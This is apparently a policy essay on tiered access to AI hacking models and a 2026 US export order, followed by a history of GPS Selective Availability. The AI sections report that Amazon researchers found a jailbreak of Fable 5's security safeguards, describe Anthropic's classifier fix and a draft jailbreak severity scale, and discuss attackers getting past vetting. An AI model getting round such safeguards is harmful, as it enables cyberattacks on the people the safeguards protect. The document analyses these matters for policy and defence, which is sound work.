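| Stops 99% of attackers, wrongly rejects 20% of others | 0.2 on average | 1,996 |

A second attempt seems worthwhile here because it admits 474 more legitimate users and only two more attackers. Further attempts would soon help only the attackers. After seven attempts, almost all legitimate applicants would have access, but so would more than half of the attackers. A designer should probably allow one or two appeals and require new evidence for each.

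In practice, the results of repeated checks are not independent. An honest applicant with the wrong paperwork will fail the same check twice, and an attacker may learn from a rejection what to forge next. A company can count the people it rejects, but it can only estimate how many applicants are malicious and how many of those it admits, because attackers who pass do not identify themselves.

### What an identity check cannot show

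A passport and an accreditation show who someone is and what work they have done, but not what they intend to do next. Marshall and colleagues list this among the obstacles to verified access in biology, along with shared credentials, forged identities and uneven oversight. A qualified virologist with a grievance would pass every check on identity and training, yet be more dangerous than most people who failed them.

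Verified users can also pass on what they get. Someone could sell the use of an account, or run requests for a friend and send back the answers. A security key makes this less convenient but cannot prevent it, because the legitimate owner is there to use the key. Limits on the number of users, background checks and retained data help more, because they give the provider or employer a chance to notice unusual activity.

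Security keys do help against account theft, which is a different problem. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* describes a criminal trade in compromised accounts and argues that hardware keys make it more expensive. Yubico sells such keys, but the argument is sound because a thief who has only the password cannot log in.

Stolen accounts could easily matter more than bad applicants. In the invented example, the check admits 9,483 people, including two attackers it missed. If thieves took over one in a thousand of those accounts each year, they would control about nine. A perfect check would remove only the two attackers, while better login protection could remove most of the nine thieves. This supports both companies' decision to tighten their login rules as they admitted more people.

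Limiting access to a small group does not guarantee security either. Futurism reported that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos when only about 50 organisations had official access.

### Broad access or a small chosen group

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected powerful hacking models to spread soon, but drew different conclusions. When OpenAI launched its programme, it predicted that many providers would soon offer such models, some open-weight, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports Anthropic's forecast that models like Mythos could become more common within six to 12 months. Anthropic concluded that a small group should use that time to repair the most important software.

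OpenAI supports broad access partly for reasons of fairness. In April it argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that objective criteria and automated checks should replace individual judgements where possible. Invitations will tend to go to large, well-connected organisations, but small hospitals and volunteer programmers also have systems to protect and are unlikely to know anyone at an AI company.

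The strongest argument for limiting access to a small group is that its security repairs also protect people who can't use the model. If one company fixes a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. The 10,000 flaws found by Glasswing partners suggest that a few well-placed users can find many of the flaws in widely used software. But those flaws still have to be repaired, and repairs to other people's software don't fix the software an organisation writes for itself.

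Anthropic has since tried to offer the benefits of a model without direct access to it. According to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it began running its Claude Security product on Mythos 5 in August. Claude Security scans a customer's code and lists vulnerabilities and possible patches, but users cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This greatly limits what a malicious customer can do, though a list of flaws in someone else's code would still help an attacker.

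The invented example gives a rough way to compare the two approaches. The check admits 9,481 legitimate users and two attackers, so broad access does more good than harm if:

extra harm per attacker < 9,481 / 2 × benefit per legitimate user

The extra harm can therefore be up to about 4,700 times the benefit. If thieves also control nine accounts, the limit falls to about 860 times. Extra harm means harm beyond what an attacker could do with the public version or another company's model.

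Broad access probably does more good than harm for analysing malicious software or checking a known flaw, because other tools already help attackers with such work. For attacks on a power grid, or for the most dangerous biology, the harm from one successful attack could outweigh the benefit to thousands of users. It makes more sense to limit access there to a small, closely supervised group, and to refuse some requests from everyone.

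The two companies have in practice moved towards the same arrangement. OpenAI reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for a limited group, and Anthropic now accepts individual researchers for Defense Access and aims to decide within two days. They still disagree, mostly about where to draw the boundary and who should help draw it. Anthropic shares decisions about its top tier with the US government, which can contribute intelligence about applicants that no company has. Sharing these decisions also gives one government influence over which defenders in other countries get the best tools.

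## Restricting AI models by nationality: the US order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions, one for the public and a less restricted one for trusted defenders. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both versions offline for everyone for two weeks.

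### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days before that order, President Trump chose a voluntary approach to the same kind of model. He had cancelled an earlier signing event in May because, as PBS reported, he disliked the text and feared it would endanger the American lead over China.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order the president signed on 2 June, provides for access in stages. A developer may give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. A model is covered if the director of the National Security Agency decides that its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

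The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help defenders get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These defenders included rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which could expect an invitation from an AI company.

The section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. This limit applies only to that section, so the Commerce Department still had its powers under export law.

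### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards on security work, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

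The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguard. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

The models were three days old, so probably few customers relied on them heavily, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. Some users lost more. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. The same order would have done far more damage if businesses had been using the models for a year.

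### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

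The less restricted version therefore returned first, although the reported weakness was in the public one. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about users they could not identify. They knew the listed organisations and were willing to trust them to give foreign staff access. For these users, the government was in effect judging eligibility by employer instead of nationality.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a small group of partners. Two White House offices had asked for the limit, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners would get access and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers one by one. OpenAI's *Previewing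 GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives a milder account, saying that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but refusing would have been risky because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. It objected publicly, saying that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI said it was cooperating while officials developed "a repeatable process for future model releases".

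The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | A set of US organisations, with others under discussion |

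The government still had influence over the upper tier after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with officials on when other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, would get Mythos 5.

### What Anthropic changed

Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

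The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the new classifier closed a small gap in safeguards that the department's own experts already rated highly.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

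- It would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and lend them technical staff during testing.
- It would tell them quickly about significant ways around the safeguards.
- It would provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of a "jailbreak", a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Companies and governments had no agreed standard of this kind in June, which helps to explain why the same report could look trivial to Anthropic and alarming to officials.

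It is unclear which of these steps persuaded the government. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that suits a licensing system better than a voluntary one. Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A government should be able to answer those questions before it imposes a restriction.

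### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case publicly. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable and called the order a reluctant last resort. His account carries some weight because the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

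Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and that weaker models could find them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with the report could check it. If the result holds, the order fails the test of scarce substitutes, at least for the capability that prompted it.

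But officials could not have been sure of that on 12 June. A narrow jailbreak might have led to a broader one, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a way around most safeguards. Because a provider can restore a hosted model within days and nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid, there is a reasonable argument for pausing the public version while experts examine the evidence.

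The weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor argument for what the government did. The Glasswing partners who used Mythos 5 had permission to do security work that Fable 5 blocked, so the weakness was no reason to cut them off. Nationality also has little to do with the danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, but the letter did not restrict American users.

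Critics also attacked how the government reached its decision. CEPA points out that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the order came within a day of a company's complaint. In R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a security researcher who had read the findings calls the order "an own goal" because it took a useful tool away from defenders.

The order also came during a court fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility. But without a published standard, they could not show that they would have treated another company the same way.

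The two sides shared some ground on principle despite their quarrel. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wanted it to do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, and neither fits the order well:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the same section requires.
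- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** allows the department to demand a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter to Anthropic covered foreigners from every country, including close allies such as Canada and Britain.

To use either power against a hosted model, the department also had to show that export law covers the model and that letting a foreigner use it counts as exporting it.

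The law covers "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no such item. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had controlled model weights, but no rule had treated a whole model as controlled technology.

The claim that remote use is an export was even bolder. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the industry had relied on them for years. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release of it.

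Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling, which helps to show how far the law could plausibly go:

| What the government controls | How well export law fits | Whom the control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who handle them, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such answers |
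| Any use of the model | Doubtfully, because remote use of software has not counted as an export | All foreign users |

Controlling dangerous answers seems the most promising theory for a case like this, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards were too weak to stop those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

The government could also have argued that access amounts to release because a rival can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this difficult to square with the existing rules, which exempt object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of copying does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

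Congress had meanwhile been working on a law to fill the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The large majority suggests that members thought the bureau did not already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

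The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-November, ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports. In early December, three other bills on chips and chip-making equipment were on their way into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The bureau's own rule of November 2026 on rented computing power is legally safer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply the chips when the supplier knows how customers will use them remotely. The bureau therefore did not have to treat the remote use itself as an export.

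### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued the government in Washington, in a case that might have settled the question. Legion is an American company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and asked the court to cancel it.

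Legion probably exaggerated when it described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company was still integrating Fable 5 into its products, and Anthropic's older models were available throughout. But Legion's case shows that nationality was a poor proxy for danger. The government had cited a risk from hostile military intelligence services, yet the order would have stopped Canadians from writing software for American lawyers even if Anthropic had been able to apply it precisely.

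Legion dropped the case once the models came back, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, so no court ruled on whether using a model is an export. A government that restricts a product for only a few weeks will often avoid such a ruling, because customers have little reason to keep paying lawyers once they have it back.

### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

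An AI company typically knows a user's email address, payment details and approximate location, but these don't establish nationality. It could mistake a French engineer living in California for an American, or an American living in Paris for a French citizen. Anthropic would also have had to identify permanent residents, because US export rules treat them like citizens. It would have needed passports or immigration documents from a user base that it put at hundreds of millions of people.

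Nationality is even harder to check for business customers. Many companies build a model into their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, so the provider knows the company but not the person using the product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance may extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to the model. If an American firm's software agent sends a request on behalf of a Canadian employee, only the firm can know that the user is Canadian.

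Even a very accurate check would have left Anthropic exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 100 million foreign users and a check that wrongly clears one in a thousand of them:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 foreign users admitted

Giving access to even one restricted user by mistake could count as an unlicensed export, and the letter threatened criminal penalties. A company facing that risk will shut down access completely rather than rely on a check that is 99.9% accurate.

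A tier defined by nationality therefore works only if the supplier already knows its users' nationality or has time to find out. GPS did not have this problem because the Defense Department had to identify only the users of the upper tier. The November rule on rented chips gives data centres 90 days to get a licence, whereas the order to Anthropic took effect immediately.

Before choosing a criterion, a government should ask the supplier what it records about its users. A list of approved organisations, like the one in Lutnick's second letter, is much easier to apply than a nationality rule, and a supplier can start with customers it has already vetted. If the danger is too urgent to sort users, the government should openly order a suspension for everyone and review it within days. The letter of 12 June also led to a suspension for everyone, but it left that decision to Anthropic and set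 no review date.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies that use frontier models to prepare by identifying every system that calls one, including systems that automatically adopt the latest version, and by checking whether contracts and data rules allow a switch to another model.

### What became of the repeatable process

By early August, officials had finished the framework promised in the June executive order, but they decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The tests of hacking ability and the threshold for a covered model are classified, though The Next Web reports that the framework itself is not.

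Some of the rulebook's contents have leaked. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers may submit a nearly finished model to officials from several agencies for a review of up to 30 days. The company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review.

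Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Yet review before release matters most for open-weight models, because no one can recall them afterwards.

For tiered access, the biggest gap is how trusted partners will be chosen. Axios could not establish who would qualify, or whether any foreign government would. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to appear less capable than it is, but that reason does not apply to the conditions for becoming a partner. A hospital or an allied government cannot meet conditions it has never seen, so early access is likely to go to organisations that officials and AI companies already know.

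In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers, which concern how companies supervise their models: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord deals with access only in the sense of preventing models from breaking into other systems, and does not set rules on who may use the models.

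Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement gave no date for rules on trusted partners or foreign users. The Commerce Department can still send another company a letter like the one of 12 June. Such letters are confidential, so the public might learn of one only when a model becomes unavailable.

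## Deciding when to stop: how Selective Availability was ended

In May 1995, two expert panels advised Congress that the Defense Department should stop using Selective Availability (SA) immediately. President Clinton ended it five years later, and another seven years passed before the government decided to buy satellites without the feature. Switching SA off took only a software command. Most of the delay happened because officials wanted to keep SA until the armed forces had proved they could deny GPS to an enemy in some other way.

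### Signs of failure

The first problem with Selective Availability (SA) was that US troops were using civilian receivers, whose accuracy it reduced. When the Gulf War began in 1991, US forces had only 550 of the portable military receivers made for combat troops, according to *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026). Soldiers reportedly asked their parents to post them civilian models, which they taped to their vehicles. By 1994 the US military was using tens of thousands of civilian receivers. When the Defense Department set SA to zero for these troops, during the war and again in Haiti, any enemy soldier with a civilian receiver got the same improvement in accuracy.

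The second sign was that taxpayers were paying the Defense Department to add an error and the Transportation Department to remove it. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Transportation Department, awarded a $475 million contract to develop WAAS, its continent-wide correction system. The Defense Department regarded WAAS as a threat to national security, according to the space policy analyst Weeden (2025). Only part of the $475 million counts as a cost of SA, however, because aircraft needed WAAS for other reasons too.

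SA also had a less visible drawback for the military itself. The National Academy of Public Administration, in its joint summary with the National Research Council, called SA "a mental crutch" for many in military commands. Commanders assumed that they could increase the error in a crisis, so they put less effort into jamming and other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. The assumption was unrealistic because increasing the error would have endangered civilian users everywhere.

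### The $22 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of SA's commercial cost comes from *Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton* (Dyment, 1995), a consultant's forecast of the North American market for GPS products and services from 1994 to 2003. According to the National Research Council, which received the report, the forecast totals were about $42 billion with SA on and $64 billion with it off. Ending SA would therefore add about $22 billion, or 52%.

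The figure has several weaknesses:

- It leaves out the rest of the world. The National Academy of Public Administration expected 55% of the GPS market to be outside the United States by 2005.
- The higher forecast includes improvements besides the end of SA. Dyment assumed that public accuracy would go from 100 metres to 20 when SA ended, then to 15 with a second civilian frequency and to 5 with better ground control. Some of the $22 billion belongs to those later upgrades.
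- Sales are a poor measure of benefit. If a boat owner bought a correction receiver to get around SA, the purchase raised the total for the market with SA on, although it only repaired a loss that the government had caused.

Market forecasts from this period were also often uncertain. The National Academy of Public Administration surveyed 70 companies, received answers from 49, and predicted a world market of at least $11 billion by 2000. In May 2000, the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the market at $8 billion. Dyment's estimate is reasonable evidence that SA was holding the market back, but weak evidence of how much.

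Another argument for keeping SA was that it helped American companies, which led the market in equipment and services for correcting the error. The National Research Council accepted that this had been true, but expected the advantage to disappear within one or two years because foreign manufacturers, especially in Japan, already had the technology. A restriction can create an industry that profits from getting around it, so officials should ask whether a company that defends the restriction is part of that industry.

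### Competing advice, and a ten-year deadline

The expert studies of 1995 mostly agreed that the United States should protect its forces by jamming GPS in a war zone and building military receivers that could find the encrypted signal without first using the public one. They differed on whether SA had to stay until these measures were ready.

The National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration recommended setting Selective Availability (SA) to zero immediately and deactivating it after three years. Until then, the President and the Secretary of Defense would keep the right to restore it to its existing level. The two bodies saw little danger in a gap between SA and its replacement because they thought SA was already failing to deny adversaries accurate positions.

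RAND was more cautious. In *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) called for a clear national policy, less military use of civilian receivers, and equipment to deny GPS signals selectively. They did not recommend switching SA off. They also advised the United States against broadcasting accuracy corrections over wide areas, which WAAS was designed to do, until the country had military countermeasures or international agreements against misuse.

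Congress then tried to force a decision. Section 279 of the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Defense Department from using SA against civilians after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces and making its own receivers harder to jam. The plan had to give dates by which both could be operational.

The condition was weak because the ban would lift once the department submitted the plan, whether or not the plan worked. SA remained on after 1 May, so the department presumably met the condition. But the law did require the department to describe what had to be in place, and by when, before it could do without SA.

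In March 1996, about a month before that deadline, President Clinton approved a directive on GPS. Weeden reports that it followed nearly a year of often contentious debate between departments. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) summarises its terms. The government intended to stop using SA within ten years, in a way that gave the armed forces time and money to prepare. From 2000, the President would decide every year whether to continue using SA, based on the Secretary of Defense's recommendation. A permanent board, chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation Departments, would manage GPS.

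| Proposal or decision | When SA should stop | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council and National Academy of Public Administration, 1995 | Immediately, with the ability to restore it removed after three years | None |
| Pace and colleagues, 1995 | No date | Not applicable |
| Congress's ban | 1 May 1996 | Lifted if the Defense Department submitted a plan |
| Clinton's directive, March 1996 | By 2006 | Armed forces have time and resources to prepare |

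The directive improved on earlier policy mainly by requiring someone to decide each year whether to continue SA. That requirement began only in 2000, though, so the Defense Department could leave SA on for four more years without having to justify it. The ten-year limit was also only a statement of intent, which a later president could have changed.

### Local jamming and the M-code signal

The directive made the Defense Department responsible for preventing hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use. The department chose local jamming, as the 1995 studies had recommended, in which a transmitter drowns out the satellites' faint signals with noise. Arthur Money, then an assistant secretary of defense, gave the example of a conflict in the Balkans, where US forces could deny the signal locally without affecting users in Berlin or Athens.

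Jamming could also affect American receivers, because the public code and the older encrypted military code share the centre of one frequency band, L1. Porteous and Kaplan point out that a jammer strong enough to deny the public code to an enemy 200 miles away might also disrupt the military code for American troops nearby.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how near. They put the military code's advantage under jamming at 10 decibels, which means that it can withstand ten times as much jamming power. In open space, the power received from a jammer falls with the square of the distance, so the military code fails at a distance of:

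200 miles / √10 = 63 miles

American receivers within about 63 miles of the jammer would therefore lose the military code on L1 too. Hills and the curve of the Earth would change that distance, but jamming would still interfere with American receivers. The National Research Council proposed that US forces rely on the military code on the second frequency, L2, while jamming L1.

A newer military signal, M-code, avoids most of the problem by placing its power in two parts, one on either side of the centre of the band. A jammer can then fill the centre with noise and block the public code while leaving M-code usable.

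M-code is expensive because it needs new equipment on satellites, on the ground, and in ships, aircraft and missiles. OCX, the ground control system designed to manage M-code, had cost $6.3 billion when the US Space Force cancelled it in April 2026. If Clinton had waited for the whole M-code system before ending SA, civilians might have had the degraded signal for decades longer.

### Why SA ended in May 2000

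The final review began in December 1998, according to the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000). Money asked the joint staff of the armed forces to plan for the end of SA, and working groups from the four services and the intelligence agencies spent 14 months on it. Money received their report on 17 February 2000, shortly after a final test had convinced the department that it could deny GPS signals locally.

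The groups were preparing for the President's first annual review, due that October. But on 26 April Defense Secretary William Cohen recommended ending SA, and Clinton approved the change two days later. SA went to zero on 2 May, about six years before the deadline. The early date has two main explanations.

Porteous and Kaplan attribute the end of SA to the speed of American innovation in commerce, technology and politics. Commercial receivers had become far more common than military ones. Differential corrections had removed much of the error that SA introduced, and jamming offered a better defence. Politically, the Pentagon needed a reason to modernise GPS when defence budgets were flat or falling, and the growing civilian market supplied one. In 1997, the Transportation Department agreed to pay for a second civilian signal, and the Defense Department agreed to investigate a new signal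 exclusively for the military.

These pressures explain why SA had become hard to defend, but most of them already existed in 1995, so they do not explain why it ended when it did. M-code, which Porteous and Kaplan include among the technical reasons, cannot explain the date either, because it was still in development.

Weeden connects the early date to foreign competition. The European Union had started a satellite navigation programme, Galileo, in 1999, and American officials wanted GPS to remain the world's standard. They believed other countries would have less reason to build competing systems if GPS was free and accurate, which would leave more of the world dependent on a system the US military controlled.

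A memo published by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) strongly supports Weeden's explanation. On 28 April 2000, National Security Adviser Samuel Berger and science adviser Neal Lane told Clinton that a decision now might influence the Europeans, who were still deciding whether to develop Galileo. They wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development."

Officials gave reporters a different account three days later. James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said that other countries' systems were "not really a driver" of the decision. Reporters also asked about an international conference on radio frequencies that opened on 8 May. Money said the conference was not the motive, though he thought those attending would welcome the news. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) suggested that the United States had timed the announcement to help it negotiate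 there, since GPS and Galileo were competing for frequencies.

The private memo is better evidence of Galileo's role than the public denial, but it doesn't show that Galileo was the only reason for ending SA. The memo also reports Cohen's finding that SA had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the benefits of ending it, and the review started in 1998, before Galileo became a formal programme. Most likely, civilian use and differential corrections made the end of SA almost inevitable, the jamming test made it acceptable to the Pentagon, and the White House acted before October because of Galileo.

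### Assurances while the feature remained

Clinton's order set SA to zero but also told the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent its reactivation, so civilian users got the better signal without any guarantee of keeping it. Berger and Lane argued in their memo that removing the feature would be costly and that it might be useful against an unforeseen threat.

Their doubts became pressing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Six days later, the board managing GPS announced that SA had been off since May 2000 and that the government still did not intend to use it again. In the same announcement, preserved in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*, the board reminded users that GPS remained "responsive to the National Command Authorities", meaning the President and the Secretary of Defense.

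The board issued another assurance on 21 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, promising that the United States could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without degrading civilian use elsewhere. This was more convincing than the first notice because it explained why the government would not need SA. But a company planning a product that depended on accurate GPS still had to trust the intentions of future presidents.

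In March 2007, a new advisory board on satellite navigation first met under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. He had also chaired the National Academy of Public Administration panel that in 1995 recommended ending SA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*, the board objected to the Air Force's plan to put SA on the next generation of satellites, GPS III, because it thought the feature caused international mistrust and added cost and weight. Schlesinger said he could no longer imagine a scenario in which SA would be credible.

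In September 2007, President George W. Bush accepted the Defense Department's recommendation to stop buying satellites with Selective Availability (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 2007). The decision applied to future purchases, so it did not remove the feature from satellites already in orbit. The government's page on *Selective Availability* describes the decision as making the policy of 2000 permanent and removing a source of uncertainty for users.

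### Galileo and the dispute over its protected signal

Europe continued with Galileo even after the United States ended SA. Weeden traces European interest in satellite navigation to the 1980s, when Europe explored an international system and a share in running GPS. The United States blocked both. The European Union then pursued its own system to gain independence and support its space industry. American attempts to dissuade it mostly made it more determined.

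*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the possibility of losing GPS in a crisis was enough to drive allies and rivals to build alternatives. This fits Galileo fairly well, although industrial policy mattered too. It cannot fully explain rival systems, since Russia's GLONASS was already nearing completion in 1995. SA probably made Galileo easier to justify, but a more accurate GPS signal could not remove Europe's objection to depending on a foreign military.

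Galileo also threatened the method that had replaced SA. The European Union planned a protected signal for authorised users (PRS) on the same frequencies as M-code, the US military signal. It promoted PRS as "jam-proof" because the United States could not jam it without also jamming M-code. Weeden notes that it is uncertain whether this plan was technically feasible, but it worried American officials.

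In December 2001, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to several European defence ministers asking them to help change Galileo's design. Some agreed with him, but defence ministers did not make the decisions about Galileo. The United States and Europe settled the dispute in June 2004. Europe moved PRS so that it no longer directly overlapped M-code, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and free to use.

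The agreement preserved the American ability to jam other signals locally, but the United States had to accept that it would not control satellite navigation worldwide. American policy of December 2004 said that civilian GPS services were essential parts of an international network and should match or exceed foreign services. China has since built a global system too, and Japan and India have regional ones. Many smartphones use several systems at once, so degrading GPS alone would now deny an adversary even less than it did in the 1990s.

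### The new gap between civilian and military users

Since SA ended, the main advantage of the military tier has been its resistance to interference. Governments unintentionally increased this advantage when they made their civilian signals compatible. They put those signals on the same or similar frequencies so that receivers could work with several systems, and kept their military signals apart. A jammer can therefore block all the civilian signals at once without affecting the military ones.

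According to Weeden, American officials in the 1990s believed that the United States would probably be the only country capable of effective navigation warfare. But jamming has spread to other armed forces, and even to truck drivers who don't want their employers to track them. A related attack, spoofing, uses false signals to make a receiver report the wrong position. According to a 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association for people in international flight operations, spoofing was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

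RNT Foundation's *Why GPS III, and what comes after it, still falls short* (2026) attributes the problem to weak signals that are easy to jam and public specifications that make them easy to imitate. Both weaknesses existed before 2000, and SA did not prevent jamming or imitation, so restoring it would not help. But replacing SA with local jamming did affect civilian security, because it gave the Defense Department less reason to strengthen civilian signals that it might one day need to block.

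US export controls widen the gap further. Weeden reports that they restrict sales of commercial receivers that use well-known methods to resist jamming and spoofing. A pilot near a war zone may now have an accurate position most of the time, but a false position or none at all when it matters most.

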